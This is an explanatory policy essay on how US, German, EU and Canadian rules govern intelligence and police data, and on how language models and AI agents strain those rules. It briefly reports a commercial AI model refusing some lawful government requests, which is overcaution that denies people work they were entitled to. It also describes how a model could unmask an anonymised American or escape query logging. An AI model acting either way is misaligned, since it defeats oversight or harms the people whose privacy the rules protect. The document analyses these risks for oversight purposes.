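Agencies have what officials call minimisation rules to protect Americans whose messages they pick up. These limit how long an agency keeps data that nobody has reviewed, who may see it and why it may be searched, and they require agencies to hide Americans' names in reports. The executive branch writes and supervises the rules, which vary by agency and are generally weaker than the court-approved version for Section 702. For instance, when FBI agents search for an American in data collected under the executive order, none of the approvals for US person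 queries apply. The search need only have a "valid purpose" and comply with general law.

The requirement of a foreign purpose can also be interpreted broadly. The Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and Palestinian non-profits. An American organisation with even a remote connection to one of them might now fall within foreign intelligence authority. The Army kept files on American civilians in the Vietnam era under its CONUS Intel programme, but no public evidence shows the Pentagon using foreign intelligence authority against domestic organisations in this way today.

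### What a language model does to the rules

There is also no public evidence of whether, or how, the Pentagon runs language models over intercepted messages. The argument below is about how rules written for human readers would work if it did. It starts from the fact that minimisation implicitly depends on most messages going unread.

An agency must generally delete information about Americans after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence requirement. Suppose a programme collects 100 million messages a year, and 20 analysts each read 200 a day. Over 250 working days they read a million, or 1%. If they propose to keep a tenth of those, the official must consider 100,000 proposals, which at a minute each takes about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. A model could read all 100 million messages and write a reason for keeping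 each one it selects. If it also selects a tenth, the official has 10 million proposals, which would take more than 80 working years at the same pace. The official will sign them in batches, and far fewer messages will be deleted even though the five-year limit remains in force.

Under masking, if the nurse has written to a cousin in Amman whom the agency is watching, a report on the cousin will call the nurse "USP1". An analyst at another agency who wants her name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the analyst really needs it and logs the decision. But the report may also mention that USP1 works at a hospital in Ohio and flew to Amman in March. A model with access to several such reports, or to the bought location data, could work out who she is while answering a question about something else. The Just Security article cites studies in which AI agents matched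 pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of redacted interviews.

A patient analyst could do this by hand, but would have to choose to and would know that it bypassed the rule. The model may also pick the wrong person, such as a colleague who took the same flight. A formal unmasking request would catch the mistake, because the agency that wrote the report knows the real name.

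The rules on US person queries depend on someone typing an identifier, such as the nurse's email address. An analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest outside a base types no identifier, yet the answer may include the nurse even if she never used the word "protest". The model can also write, try and refine its own search terms. The FBI's unlogged filter was a much simpler case of the same problem.

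Of the three, the search log looks the easiest to repair. Software can record every step a model takes more faithfully than analysts can remember their own, and an agency could treat any answer that singles out an American as a US person query, whatever the analyst typed. An agency could keep the deletion deadline effective by counting a message as reviewed only once a person has read it, though this would remove much of the reason for using a model. Masking is the hardest to repair, because software that stops a model from guessing who USP1 is would have to recognise a correct guess, and so would need the name.

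### Tracing an answer to its sources

Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, set the standards for finished intelligence reports. Together they require analysts to document where each claim comes from, describe how good the sources are, and separate what they know from what they infer. Under Directive 206, a report must also include enough sourcing information for a reader to find the sources and check them. Directive 203 defines words of probability, so "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance.

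A language model working from its training alone can't meet these standards, because its sentences usually have no particular document as their source. If it writes that an attack is "likely", the word may not correspond to any range of probabilities. A study cited in Just Security found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60%.

Retrieval with citations fixes much of this. The software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer and cites the passage it used for each statement. A reader can open the cited report and check whether it supports the statement, which is close to what Directive 206 requires.

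The citation shows only what the model used. It doesn't show contrary reports that the search missed or that the model read and left out. It also doesn't show whether two cited reports are independent or, like the tip counted twice, come from one informant. Judging a source's credibility, as Directive 203 requires, also takes knowledge that may not be in the passage. The government has not disclosed whether its intelligence systems use retrieval at all.

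Some of the evidence that language models are unreliable is dated. The Just Security article quotes OpenAI's warning about a 2023 model, and models have improved greatly since then. The concern about errors weakens each year as models make fewer mistakes, but the concern about masking grows because better models are also better at working out who a masked label such as "USP1" refers to.

Improving a model also helps less with predictions about people. If a model identifies a building as a missile site, someone can eventually find out whether it was right. If it flags the nurse as a threat and she never does anything, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or an agent's visit deterred her. An analyst who has to decide whether to act may fear being blamed for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one.

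### Two limits in Anthropic's contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

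In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more on Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

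Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems.

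In May the Pentagon announced agreements that allow it to deploy AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Some of these companies, including OpenAI, have said their deals ban mass domestic surveillance.

The department's case is partly about democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the law. A company that decides which lawful operations its product may support takes a share of that power without answering to anyone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and stresses the uncertainty for commanders when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Pentagon's chief technology officer also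 said that law and department policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, so no extra term was needed.

The department also had specific complaints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone for permission, in real time, to go beyond either limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Separately, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. The military used a different version, but the episode shows that a model can refuse a lawful task.

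Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree less than it seems about what the law currently allows. Amodei has written that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. The Pentagon considers such purchases legal and does not regard them as mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic wanted its contract to add a protection that the law lacks. Even a contract that bans "mass domestic surveillance" may not protect the nurse in Toledo if the department's definition excludes data it has bought.

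### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws for the designation, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results conflict.

| | District court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
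| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence weak. The government relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The record showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and instead argued that it did not trust the company, citing its hostile manner in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

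The appeals court deferred much more to the defence secretary. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as simply to control or operate skilfully, whatever the intent. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing to enforce terms that the department finds unreasonable.

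The government argued in a filing that the two rulings concern separate decisions under separate statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). That is a fair point and explains how both can stand, but the rulings are still in tension. If unpredictability makes a model a supply chain risk, the eight companies' models are risks too. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unlike those companies, Anthropic refused a contract term and argued about it in public.

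On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

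### Can a contract do the work of oversight?

Anthropic could not have enforced its surveillance clause by technical means. The company can't see the department's prompts, and the District Court describes the clause as a purely contractual limit. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything. If an analyst had asked Claude to list everyone in Toledo who had been near a rally, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

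In Bovens's terms, the contract would make the Pentagon answer to a forum that cannot see its conduct. The nurse isn't a party to the agreement and may never read it. The company might also give up the clause in the next negotiation, as Anthropic did with most of its other limits, and a customer that dislikes the clause can choose a supplier that doesn't require one.

Still, contracts have some advantages. A company can write a limit in weeks, while Congress has been considering the question of bought data for years. The company's engineers also know how their model fails, which few legislators do. Anthropic's refusal also brought the Pentagon's definition of surveillance into newspapers and court records.

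The Pentagon is right that a private company is a poor choice to decide which lawful military operations go ahead. But somebody outside the department has to decide how much it may learn about Americans, and nobody currently does this for the data it buys. A contract can fill part of that gap for a while, as long as the department and its supplier both want it to.

### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

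The White House has had its own rules on AI in national security since October 2024, when President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for carrying it out. President Trump replaced both on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The full text is in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

| | 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 |
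|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Adopting AI under set safeguards | Adopting AI faster, with fewer internal hurdles |
| Surveillance | A list of forbidden uses, including tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights | A ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" |
| Checks before use | Risk and impact assessments for the most sensitive uses, with waivers | Testing and validation, with the methods left to later documents |
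| Who answers | Mostly officials inside each agency | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

The Just Security author called the older rules an important step, but thought they gave agencies too much discretion over whether to apply the safeguards and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. The rules did address the problem of tracing a model's claims, because agencies could not circulate analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that would let readers recognise it.

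NSPM-11 forbids only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorised, so it adds no limits where the law has none, as with most data purchases. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes this as paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents accountability as a central pillar, with a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier. Naming commanders and agency heads has some value, since the TALON inquiry did not identify which official should have prevented the missed reviews. Under NSPM-11, an agency head could not easily claim that the job was someone else's.

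The memorandum is stricter with suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. After this, few suppliers are likely to propose a clause like Anthropic's, even though such a clause gives a company no technical means of stopping anything.

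An agency head who makes an exception for such a company must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The text sets no similar duty to report an AI system that analyses Americans' data. It leaves reporting requirements to a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which officials had to issue within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. That policy should follow the rules for ordinary civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, so the public cannot read all of the rules.

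NSPM-11 also orders joint exchanges of data and models that agencies across the "national security enterprise" can use. The term covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or serves a national security role. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI director and the homeland security secretary, among others. The exchanges might carry only satellite pictures and radar signatures. If they carried bought phone data, a single system could show the nurse's movements to a soldier, an FBI agent and an immigration officer, who work under different laws. The memorandum does not require the conditions on a record's use to stay attached when the record moves.

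### What is left for a commander to judge

Holding commanders accountable assumes they can examine what they approve. A colonel's staff might ask an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to find people who may be helping a foreign group plan an attack on a base. The agent might run 400 searches over intercepted messages, bought location data and police reports, read 30,000 messages, and return one page with six names.

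The colonel can check that each name has citations and that the cited reports exist. The page doesn't show who else the agent considered, why it dropped them, or which reports counted against the names it kept. The agent made all of those judgements before the colonel saw anything. At one message a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read the same material. Without that time, the colonel's approval rests mostly on how well the page reads.

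Commanders have always relied on staff whose work they could not repeat, and an analyst's reasons for ignoring a report are seldom recorded. An AI agent that runs 400 searches can log each one, along with every document it opens, and staff can ask it the same question twice and compare the answers. They can also plant cases with known answers in the data and count how many it gets right, so a colonel who can't redo the agent's work can still insist on knowing how often it fails.

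Testing with planted cases works well if the agent is looking for missile sites. If it is looking for people who may be planning something, planted cases test only whether it finds what its testers imagined, and nobody knows how many real suspects would have acted. Thompson's standard would still hold the colonel responsible for using the system, since any competent officer could have foreseen this problem. If the nurse is one of the six names, a congressional committee could ask the colonel why, and the colonel might have little to add to the agent's own explanation.

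## Germany's constitutional limits on merging police and intelligence data

The German constitution, unlike NSPM-11, requires the conditions on a record's use to keep applying when the record is transferred. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which people may in principle decide who knows and uses their personal data. Every new use by the state restricts this right again and needs its own statutory basis. The right protects everyone whose data the state handles, whereas the American Privacy Act covers only citizens and permanent residents.

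Between 2013 and 2023 the court turned this right into detailed rules on what police and intelligence services may do with each other's records.

### Why police may not simply read intelligence files

The Gestapo had been both a police force and a secret service, and in 1949 the Western Allies told West Germany's founders to keep the two apart. Of Germany's three federal intelligence services, one works inside the country, one works abroad, and the Military Counter-Intelligence Service protects the armed forces. The services may watch people in secret before any crime or danger exists, because their job is to warn the government. In return, they may not arrest anyone or ask the police to use powers the services lack. Because the police can use force, the law gives them narrower powers to gather information, which usually depend on a suspected crime or a danger.

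The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) held that, under the separation principle, police and intelligence services may exchange personal data only in exceptional cases. Detectives who could freely read intelligence files would combine the services' power to watch with their own power to arrest, and the German legal order "does not allow for a secret police". An exchange that could lead to police action must serve an exceptionally important public interest and meet a clear threshold in a statute. The court added that barriers between agencies' files are not a flaw in how the state is organised, because purpose limitation requires them. In 2025 the US president ordered agencies to remove such barriers, describing them as "information silos".

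### The joint counter-terrorism database

The 2013 ruling concerned a database that parliament created in December 2006 for the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police, customs investigators, all three intelligence services, and the states' criminal police and domestic intelligence offices. The database held information on about 17,000 people, according to The Washington Times (2013).

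The database works mainly as an index. A detective who searches for a name sees basic details, such as an address and a photograph, and learns which agency entered them. To see hidden information, such as bank details or religion, the detective must ask the agency that holds it, which decides under its ordinary rules on sharing. An agency can open the hidden information directly only in an emergency, such as a present danger to someone's life. By August 2012 this had happened once, when a state police office opened a record belonging to the domestic intelligence service.

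The judges accepted this design because a match leads only to a request. Under the statute, the agency that enters a record is responsible for its accuracy and lawful collection, and the agency that searches is responsible for the search. Section 271 of the US Code set no such duties for the Army and the sheriff in the invented pickup case.

The judges objected to several details, though. The statute did not specify which other police forces could join. It covered people who supported a group that in turn supported terrorists, which might include someone who helped at a nursery run by a suspect mosque association without knowing of the suspicion. It also covered people who merely endorsed violence and an almost unlimited number of suspects' contacts. An officer could search for a religion, a type of training and a meeting place, and receive the names and addresses of everyone who matched.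 Agencies could also enter records from phone taps and bugged homes without special limits. Parliament had until the end of 2014 to fix these faults.

People seldom find out that they are in the database, so they can rarely challenge an entry in court. The judges wanted strong outside checks to make up for this. Agencies must log every access and change, and data protection officers must audit the database at least once every two years or so. The Federal Criminal Police Office must report regularly to parliament and the public. The judges also reasoned that if the law lets security agencies cooperate, it must let their overseers cooperate too. By the government's count, the logs already held about 7.7 million records, whereas the FBI's filter left no records.

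The man who brought the case could challenge the statute directly, without proving that the database contained his name, because he had no reliable way to find out. The American activists in *Laird v. Tatum* did not have that option.

### Hypothetical re-collection

The next major ruling, summarised in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against investigatory powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office* (2016), dealt with records that police want to use for a second purpose. The same authority may generally use the data to follow up leads from an earlier investigation if it is performing the same task and protecting the same interests. Any other use is a change of purpose and has to pass the test of hypothetical re-collection, in which a court asks whether the constitution would allow the state to collect the data again for the new purpose, by similarly intrusive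 means.

If police tap a phone to prevent a murder and overhear two men discussing stolen bicycles, they may not use the recording to investigate the theft, because they could not have tapped the phone for that. If the men discuss a kidnapping, the police may use the recording as long as it gives them a specific basis for investigating. They do not have to show again that there is a danger serious enough to justify the surveillance, unless the data came from bugging a home or secretly searching a computer.

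The test compares how serious the purposes are, and judges do not apply it mechanically. An agency may sometimes receive data that its own mandate would not have let it collect. If the test applied to the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, the FBI would need a purpose serious enough to justify tapping the Ohio accountant's email, but it would not need a judge's order for each search.

The court found that the office's powers to share data with other German authorities, including the Military Counter-Intelligence Service, were too broad. Two judges dissented. One of them, Justice Michael Eichberger, argued that the majority relied too heavily on its own balancing of interests and that parliament should have room to judge how serious the terrorist danger is.

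### Searching the database for new suspects

In 2014 parliament allowed agencies to use the joint database for more than finding each other's files. In certain projects they could look for links between people, groups, objects and places, and analyse the data statistically. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020) treats this as data mining, which can produce suspicions that no agency had before.

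The judges set a different threshold for each purpose. Analysis for intelligence purposes must be necessary to investigate a specific action or group that warrants surveillance. Analysis to prevent an attack requires at least an "identifiable danger", which need not be imminent. Facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and identify those involved well enough to target surveillance at them. Analysis to prosecute a crime requires a suspicion based on specific facts. The provision on prosecution had no adequate threshold, so the court struck it down and left the rest in place.

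Data may move more easily from the police to the intelligence services than in the other direction, because the police collect it under stricter rules and the services cannot use it to arrest anyone.

Apparently no agency had used the new power. The government told the court only that no project had started so far, and the judges pointed out that one could begin at any time without the public noticing.

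### hessenDATA and the 2023 ruling

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Palantir's analysis program Gotham, which its police have run as hessenDATA. The Federal Constitutional Court described the system in *Automated data analysis* (2023). At the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to it and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. It automatically copied three police databases, including the system that manages every police case, so it held data on victims and witnesses as well as suspects. Officers could add the contents of seized phones and lists of phones that had been near a particular mast. Hesse used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

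Hesse's law allowed such analysis to avert dangers and as a precaution against serious crimes that might happen later. Hamburg had copied the law but never used it. The court ruled only on the precautionary part, which accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases.

The court's reasoning starts from a weakness in purpose limitation. The principle dates from a time when people read and compared the records themselves, so their working hours limited how much they could learn. The Pentagon's rules on intercepted messages depend on the same limit. Software removes it. Even if each record is in the program lawfully, combining them can reveal far more about a person than the police could have learned by hand. The court therefore treats the analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, in addition to the rules for reusing each record.

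How much justification the police need depends on how intrusive the analysis is.

| | More intrusive | Less intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Victims, witnesses and passers-by | Suspects in serious crimes and their close contacts |
| Sources | Intelligence services, social networks, phone taps | The police force's own files |
| Loading | Automatic copies, or a link to the internet | Files that an officer adds by hand for one case |
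| Search | An open hunt for statistical oddities | A search based on facts of the case |
| Result | A machine's rating of how dangerous someone is | A list of matches, or of dangerous places |
| Method | Self-learning software whose steps nobody can retrace | Simple matching in a fixed number of steps |

The AI agent that the hypothetical colonel asked to find people helping a foreign group would fall on the more intrusive side of nearly every row in the table.

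Hesse's law set almost no limits on data or methods. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". The judges assessed what the law would permit, even though such unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible. They did not find that hessenDATA used self-learning software or rated people.

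An analysis this broad is lawful only if there is an identifiable danger to life, physical safety, liberty, the security of the state or something comparably important. Police may run an analysis before such a danger exists only if the statute narrows it substantially. The statute must expressly exclude self-learning systems, limit how much the software does without a human prompt, and either list the usable databases or require published criteria for choosing them. Only specially qualified officers may have access. Police must exclude data from bugged homes and remote computer searches, and must label or separate data from other serious intrusions before the analysis starts.

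An officer must write down why each precautionary analysis needs the particular records it uses. Data protection officers can then check a random sample. If the software compares data in complex ways, the state may also have to monitor how well it performs over time. These rules cover purpose limitation and the audit trail. The court did not decide whether Hesse actually kept to the original purposes of its data, or which safeguards AI would need, because the complainants had not argued these questions fully enough.

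Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, but only if an officer suspected a particularly serious crime, expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state, and explained this in writing. The analysis could not include anything from phone taps, long-term observation or informants.

### One phone call, step by step

In another invented example, the domestic intelligence service taps the phone of a Frankfurt man it suspects of belonging to an armed extremist group. He asks Jonas, a mechanic in Kassel, to lend him a van a week on Saturday. The Hesse police learn of the call and want to load the transcript into hessenDATA.

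1. The service must decide whether it may hand over the transcript. If the man has also talked about attacking a synagogue that Saturday, there is a kind of attack, a date and a suspect, which is probably enough for an identifiable danger. If he wants the van to move stolen tyres, the service must keep the transcript to itself.
2. Re-collection asks whether the constitution would allow the police to tap the phone for the same purpose. To prevent an attack on a synagogue it would. The police are a different authority from the one that made the recording, so this counts as a change of purpose even though both want to stop the attack.
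3. Before loading the transcript, somebody must label it as coming from a phone tap by an intelligence service. It is too late to look up the source after the analysis.
4. The analysis needs its own justification, because it compares the call with records about thousands of people who have nothing to do with it. The planned attack can justify a broad search. An officer records why the search needs each set of data, and the system logs who ran it.
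5. Six months later, a detective uses hessenDATA to look for patterns in burglaries. The label must now keep the transcript out of the results.

Most systems would probably fail at the last step. TALON's database could not identify which reports were due for deletion. In Hesse, one missing label would let 2,099 people search an intelligence service's recording for purposes that never justified making the recording.

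The steps would be the same if the Military Counter-Intelligence Service had tapped a soldier's phone. The Dutch commission on LIMC asked whether anyone had given the army its task. The German rules also require a check on each record that leaves a service.

These limits do less to ensure that the record is right. If the person who transcribed the call was unsure whether the name was Jonas or Johannes, the label for purpose limitation need not mention it. The 2013 judges recognised that entries in the joint database similarly arrive without their context and may rest on an agency's uncertain guesses, so they required the police to ask the agency that holds the file before acting. A platform that holds a copy of the transcript makes it easier to skip that step.

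### What the legislatures did next

The 2013 and 2016 rulings also affected the laws on what the domestic intelligence service could pass on. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint challenging the sharing of personal data* (2022) reports that several of the service's powers to share data were unconstitutional. Parliament had until the end of 2023 to replace them. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023), a committee report from that November, describes the bill that adapted the rules to the court's decisions.

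The police ruling, by contrast, was followed by a wave of new laws. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, points out that the court had ruled on security agencies' information powers almost three dozen times before, and that it again demanded corrections without rejecting the tool. Legislators in other states and in the federal government took this as permission. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, stressed that automated analysis was possible in principle and promised a legal basis for his state's planned system, VeRA (Euro Security's announcement, Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023)). VeRA also runs on Palantir's software.

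By September 2026 opponents had challenged two of the new laws in the Constitutional Court. In its complaint about Hesse's revised law, the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that the legislature did not sufficiently reduce the intrusion. In its July 2025 complaint against Bavaria's law, the group also objects to unclear wording, including references to other statutes (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2025). An older complaint concerns North Rhine-Westphalia, which used similar software before the ruling (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2022).

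The Hesse case may settle some of the questions about AI that the court left open in 2023. In March 2026 the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club sent the judges an opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which covers whether outsiders can audit the software, the use of police data to train AI, and the state's dependence on its supplier.

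Critics of the new laws object mostly to what goes into the platforms. The Federal Constitutional Court had explained at length how legislators could reduce the intrusion by choosing fewer databases, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislators have made so little use of this option. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and argues that building the combined database is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it, because it permanently stores data on victims, witnesses and bystanders together with data on suspects. The laws set no time limits and no threshold for this storage, which in Botta's view makes them unconstitutional. The argument has some support from *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), an October decision in which the court found part of that office's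 power to retain data unconstitutional. The court has not yet ruled on storage in an analysis platform.

Several state police forces already use automated data analysis, and new draft laws from the summer of 2026 would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to use it too. A 2024 draft law already contained such powers, and Verfassungsblog's *Welche Daten?* (2024) warned that it did too little for people with no connection to a crime. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the 2026 drafts would not stop officers from searching the entire pool of data for one small piece of information. The drafts also leave open how to prevent discrimination and how a person affected could get help from a court.

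The choice of supplier is also disputed. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that products like Palantir's shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms. He wants open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Buying from a European company would deal with foreign control, but a European program that copies every case file would raise the same constitutional questions.

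Ministers must answer to parliament for what the police do, and Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, warns that this duty becomes meaningless if they know too little about the software. In Bovens's terms, the actor (the minister) would then be unable to explain police conduct to the forum (parliament). An interior minister who has never seen how the program ranks its results can give parliament little more than the supplier's description.

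### The police case against the limits

Hesse's government told the court that terrorists, extremists and organised criminals leave more and more digital traces in many formats, and that officers cannot search them by conventional means when time is short. The official explanation of Hesse's law cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police forces in several states investigated separately. Clues can go unnoticed if each database has its own users, purposes and format.

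The court accepted much of this, finding that automated analysis serves a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method works as well. But in 2023 the police lost the freedom to run broad analyses before they could point to a danger, and such analyses had made up about 86% of Hesse's cases.

Dirk Peglow, head of the detectives' union BDK, complains mainly about delay. He wants the states' interior ministers to pass laws that comply with the constitution as quickly as possible because, he says, his colleagues fight criminal and terrorist networks with 20-year-old methods. This criticism is fairer to legislators than to the court, because legislators could have written a narrow law with a list of databases and no self-learning software, and the court explained in detail how to do so.

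The neo-Nazi murders only partly support the police's argument. Parliamentary inquiries also blamed the domestic intelligence services for failing to pass on what they knew, and hessenDATA contains none of their data. Sharing between the intelligence services and the police would have been lawful anyway, since a series of murders easily meets the threshold. The figure of 14,000 cases a year, like the Minnesota fusion centre's count of requests, measures how often officers use the program but not how often it helps.

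### Where the EU AI Act stops

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on what a system does. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools regularly fall into the Act's high-risk category. Makers of high-risk systems must document them, build in automatic logging and design them so that people can oversee their use. The Act also bans software that predicts, solely from a profile of a person, whether that person will commit a crime.

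Under Article 2 of the Act, none of this applies to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, not the operator, so it also covers a private contractor working for the army. The Act's preamble, which guides its interpretation, deals with systems that serve more than one purpose.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
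|---|---|
| Only the army uses an analysis program | No |
| A company sells one program to an intelligence service and a police force | Yes, and the company must comply, but the intelligence service's own use stays exempt |
| The police borrow a program made for the army | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
| An intelligence service starts using a police program | Not to the intelligence service's use |

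The word "exclusively" prevents a supplier from avoiding the Act by finding one military customer. But the exemption depends on how people use the system, and that can be unclear. If an intelligence service uses an exempt program to score phone calls and sends the police only one name, it is arguable whether the program has served law enforcement. The German constitutional rules would still apply to the name, because they regulate transfers of personal data, whatever software produced the data.

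The constitutional limits do less to control what happens before the transfer. The German intelligence services have been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years, and the Berlin think tank interface finds that parliament has never written specific rules for it. The 2023 ruling does not directly apply to the services, and neither does the AI Act when they act for national security. A service could therefore use self-learning software to pick Jonas out of millions of calls. The police would have to justify receiving his name, but they might have no way to find out why the software chose him.

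## Cross-agency reviewers and traceable records

To find out why an intelligence service's software picked Jonas, a reviewer would have to start with the police's records and then examine the service's. Few reviewers can do that, because most oversee a single agency or department. In 2019 Canada's parliament created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), with power to review security work across the federal government.

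### One reviewer for every department

Until then, separate bodies reviewed Canada's civilian spy service (CSIS), its electronic eavesdropping agency and its federal police, and none could follow a record from one agency to another. No independent body reviewed the armed forces' intelligence work. A committee of parliamentarians chaired by David McGuinty objected to this in April 2019, according to his *MPs say Canadian military needs external review regulation* (2019).

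NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the law entitles the agency to everything a department holds, including classified and legally privileged documents, except cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. Ministers may not edit NSIRA's findings, but NSIRA can only recommend changes. If it thinks an agency may have broken the law, it sends the minister a compliance report. In one, NSIRA found that CSIS may have acted unlawfully by not telling the minister about possible misconduct by CSIS employees. In 2025, CSIS's director approved a broader reading of the duty to inform the minister.

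Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, can approve or refuse certain activities of CSIS and the eavesdropping agency. The job is part-time, with an office budget of about C$2.6 million, according to the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report*. The commissioner issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year so far (rdnewsnow's *Federal intelligence commissioner issued record number of decisions last year* (2026)). A separate review body can read the files afterwards but can't stop an activity.

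### What NSIRA found by reading both ends

A Canadian law lets federal institutions send each other personal data for national security. The sender must be satisfied that the data will help the recipient with its security work and won't intrude on anyone's privacy more than is reasonably necessary. NSIRA's *Review of federal institutions’ disclosures of information* counts 900 such disclosures in 2024. The immigration department sent 770 of them to CSIS, up from 194 the year before.

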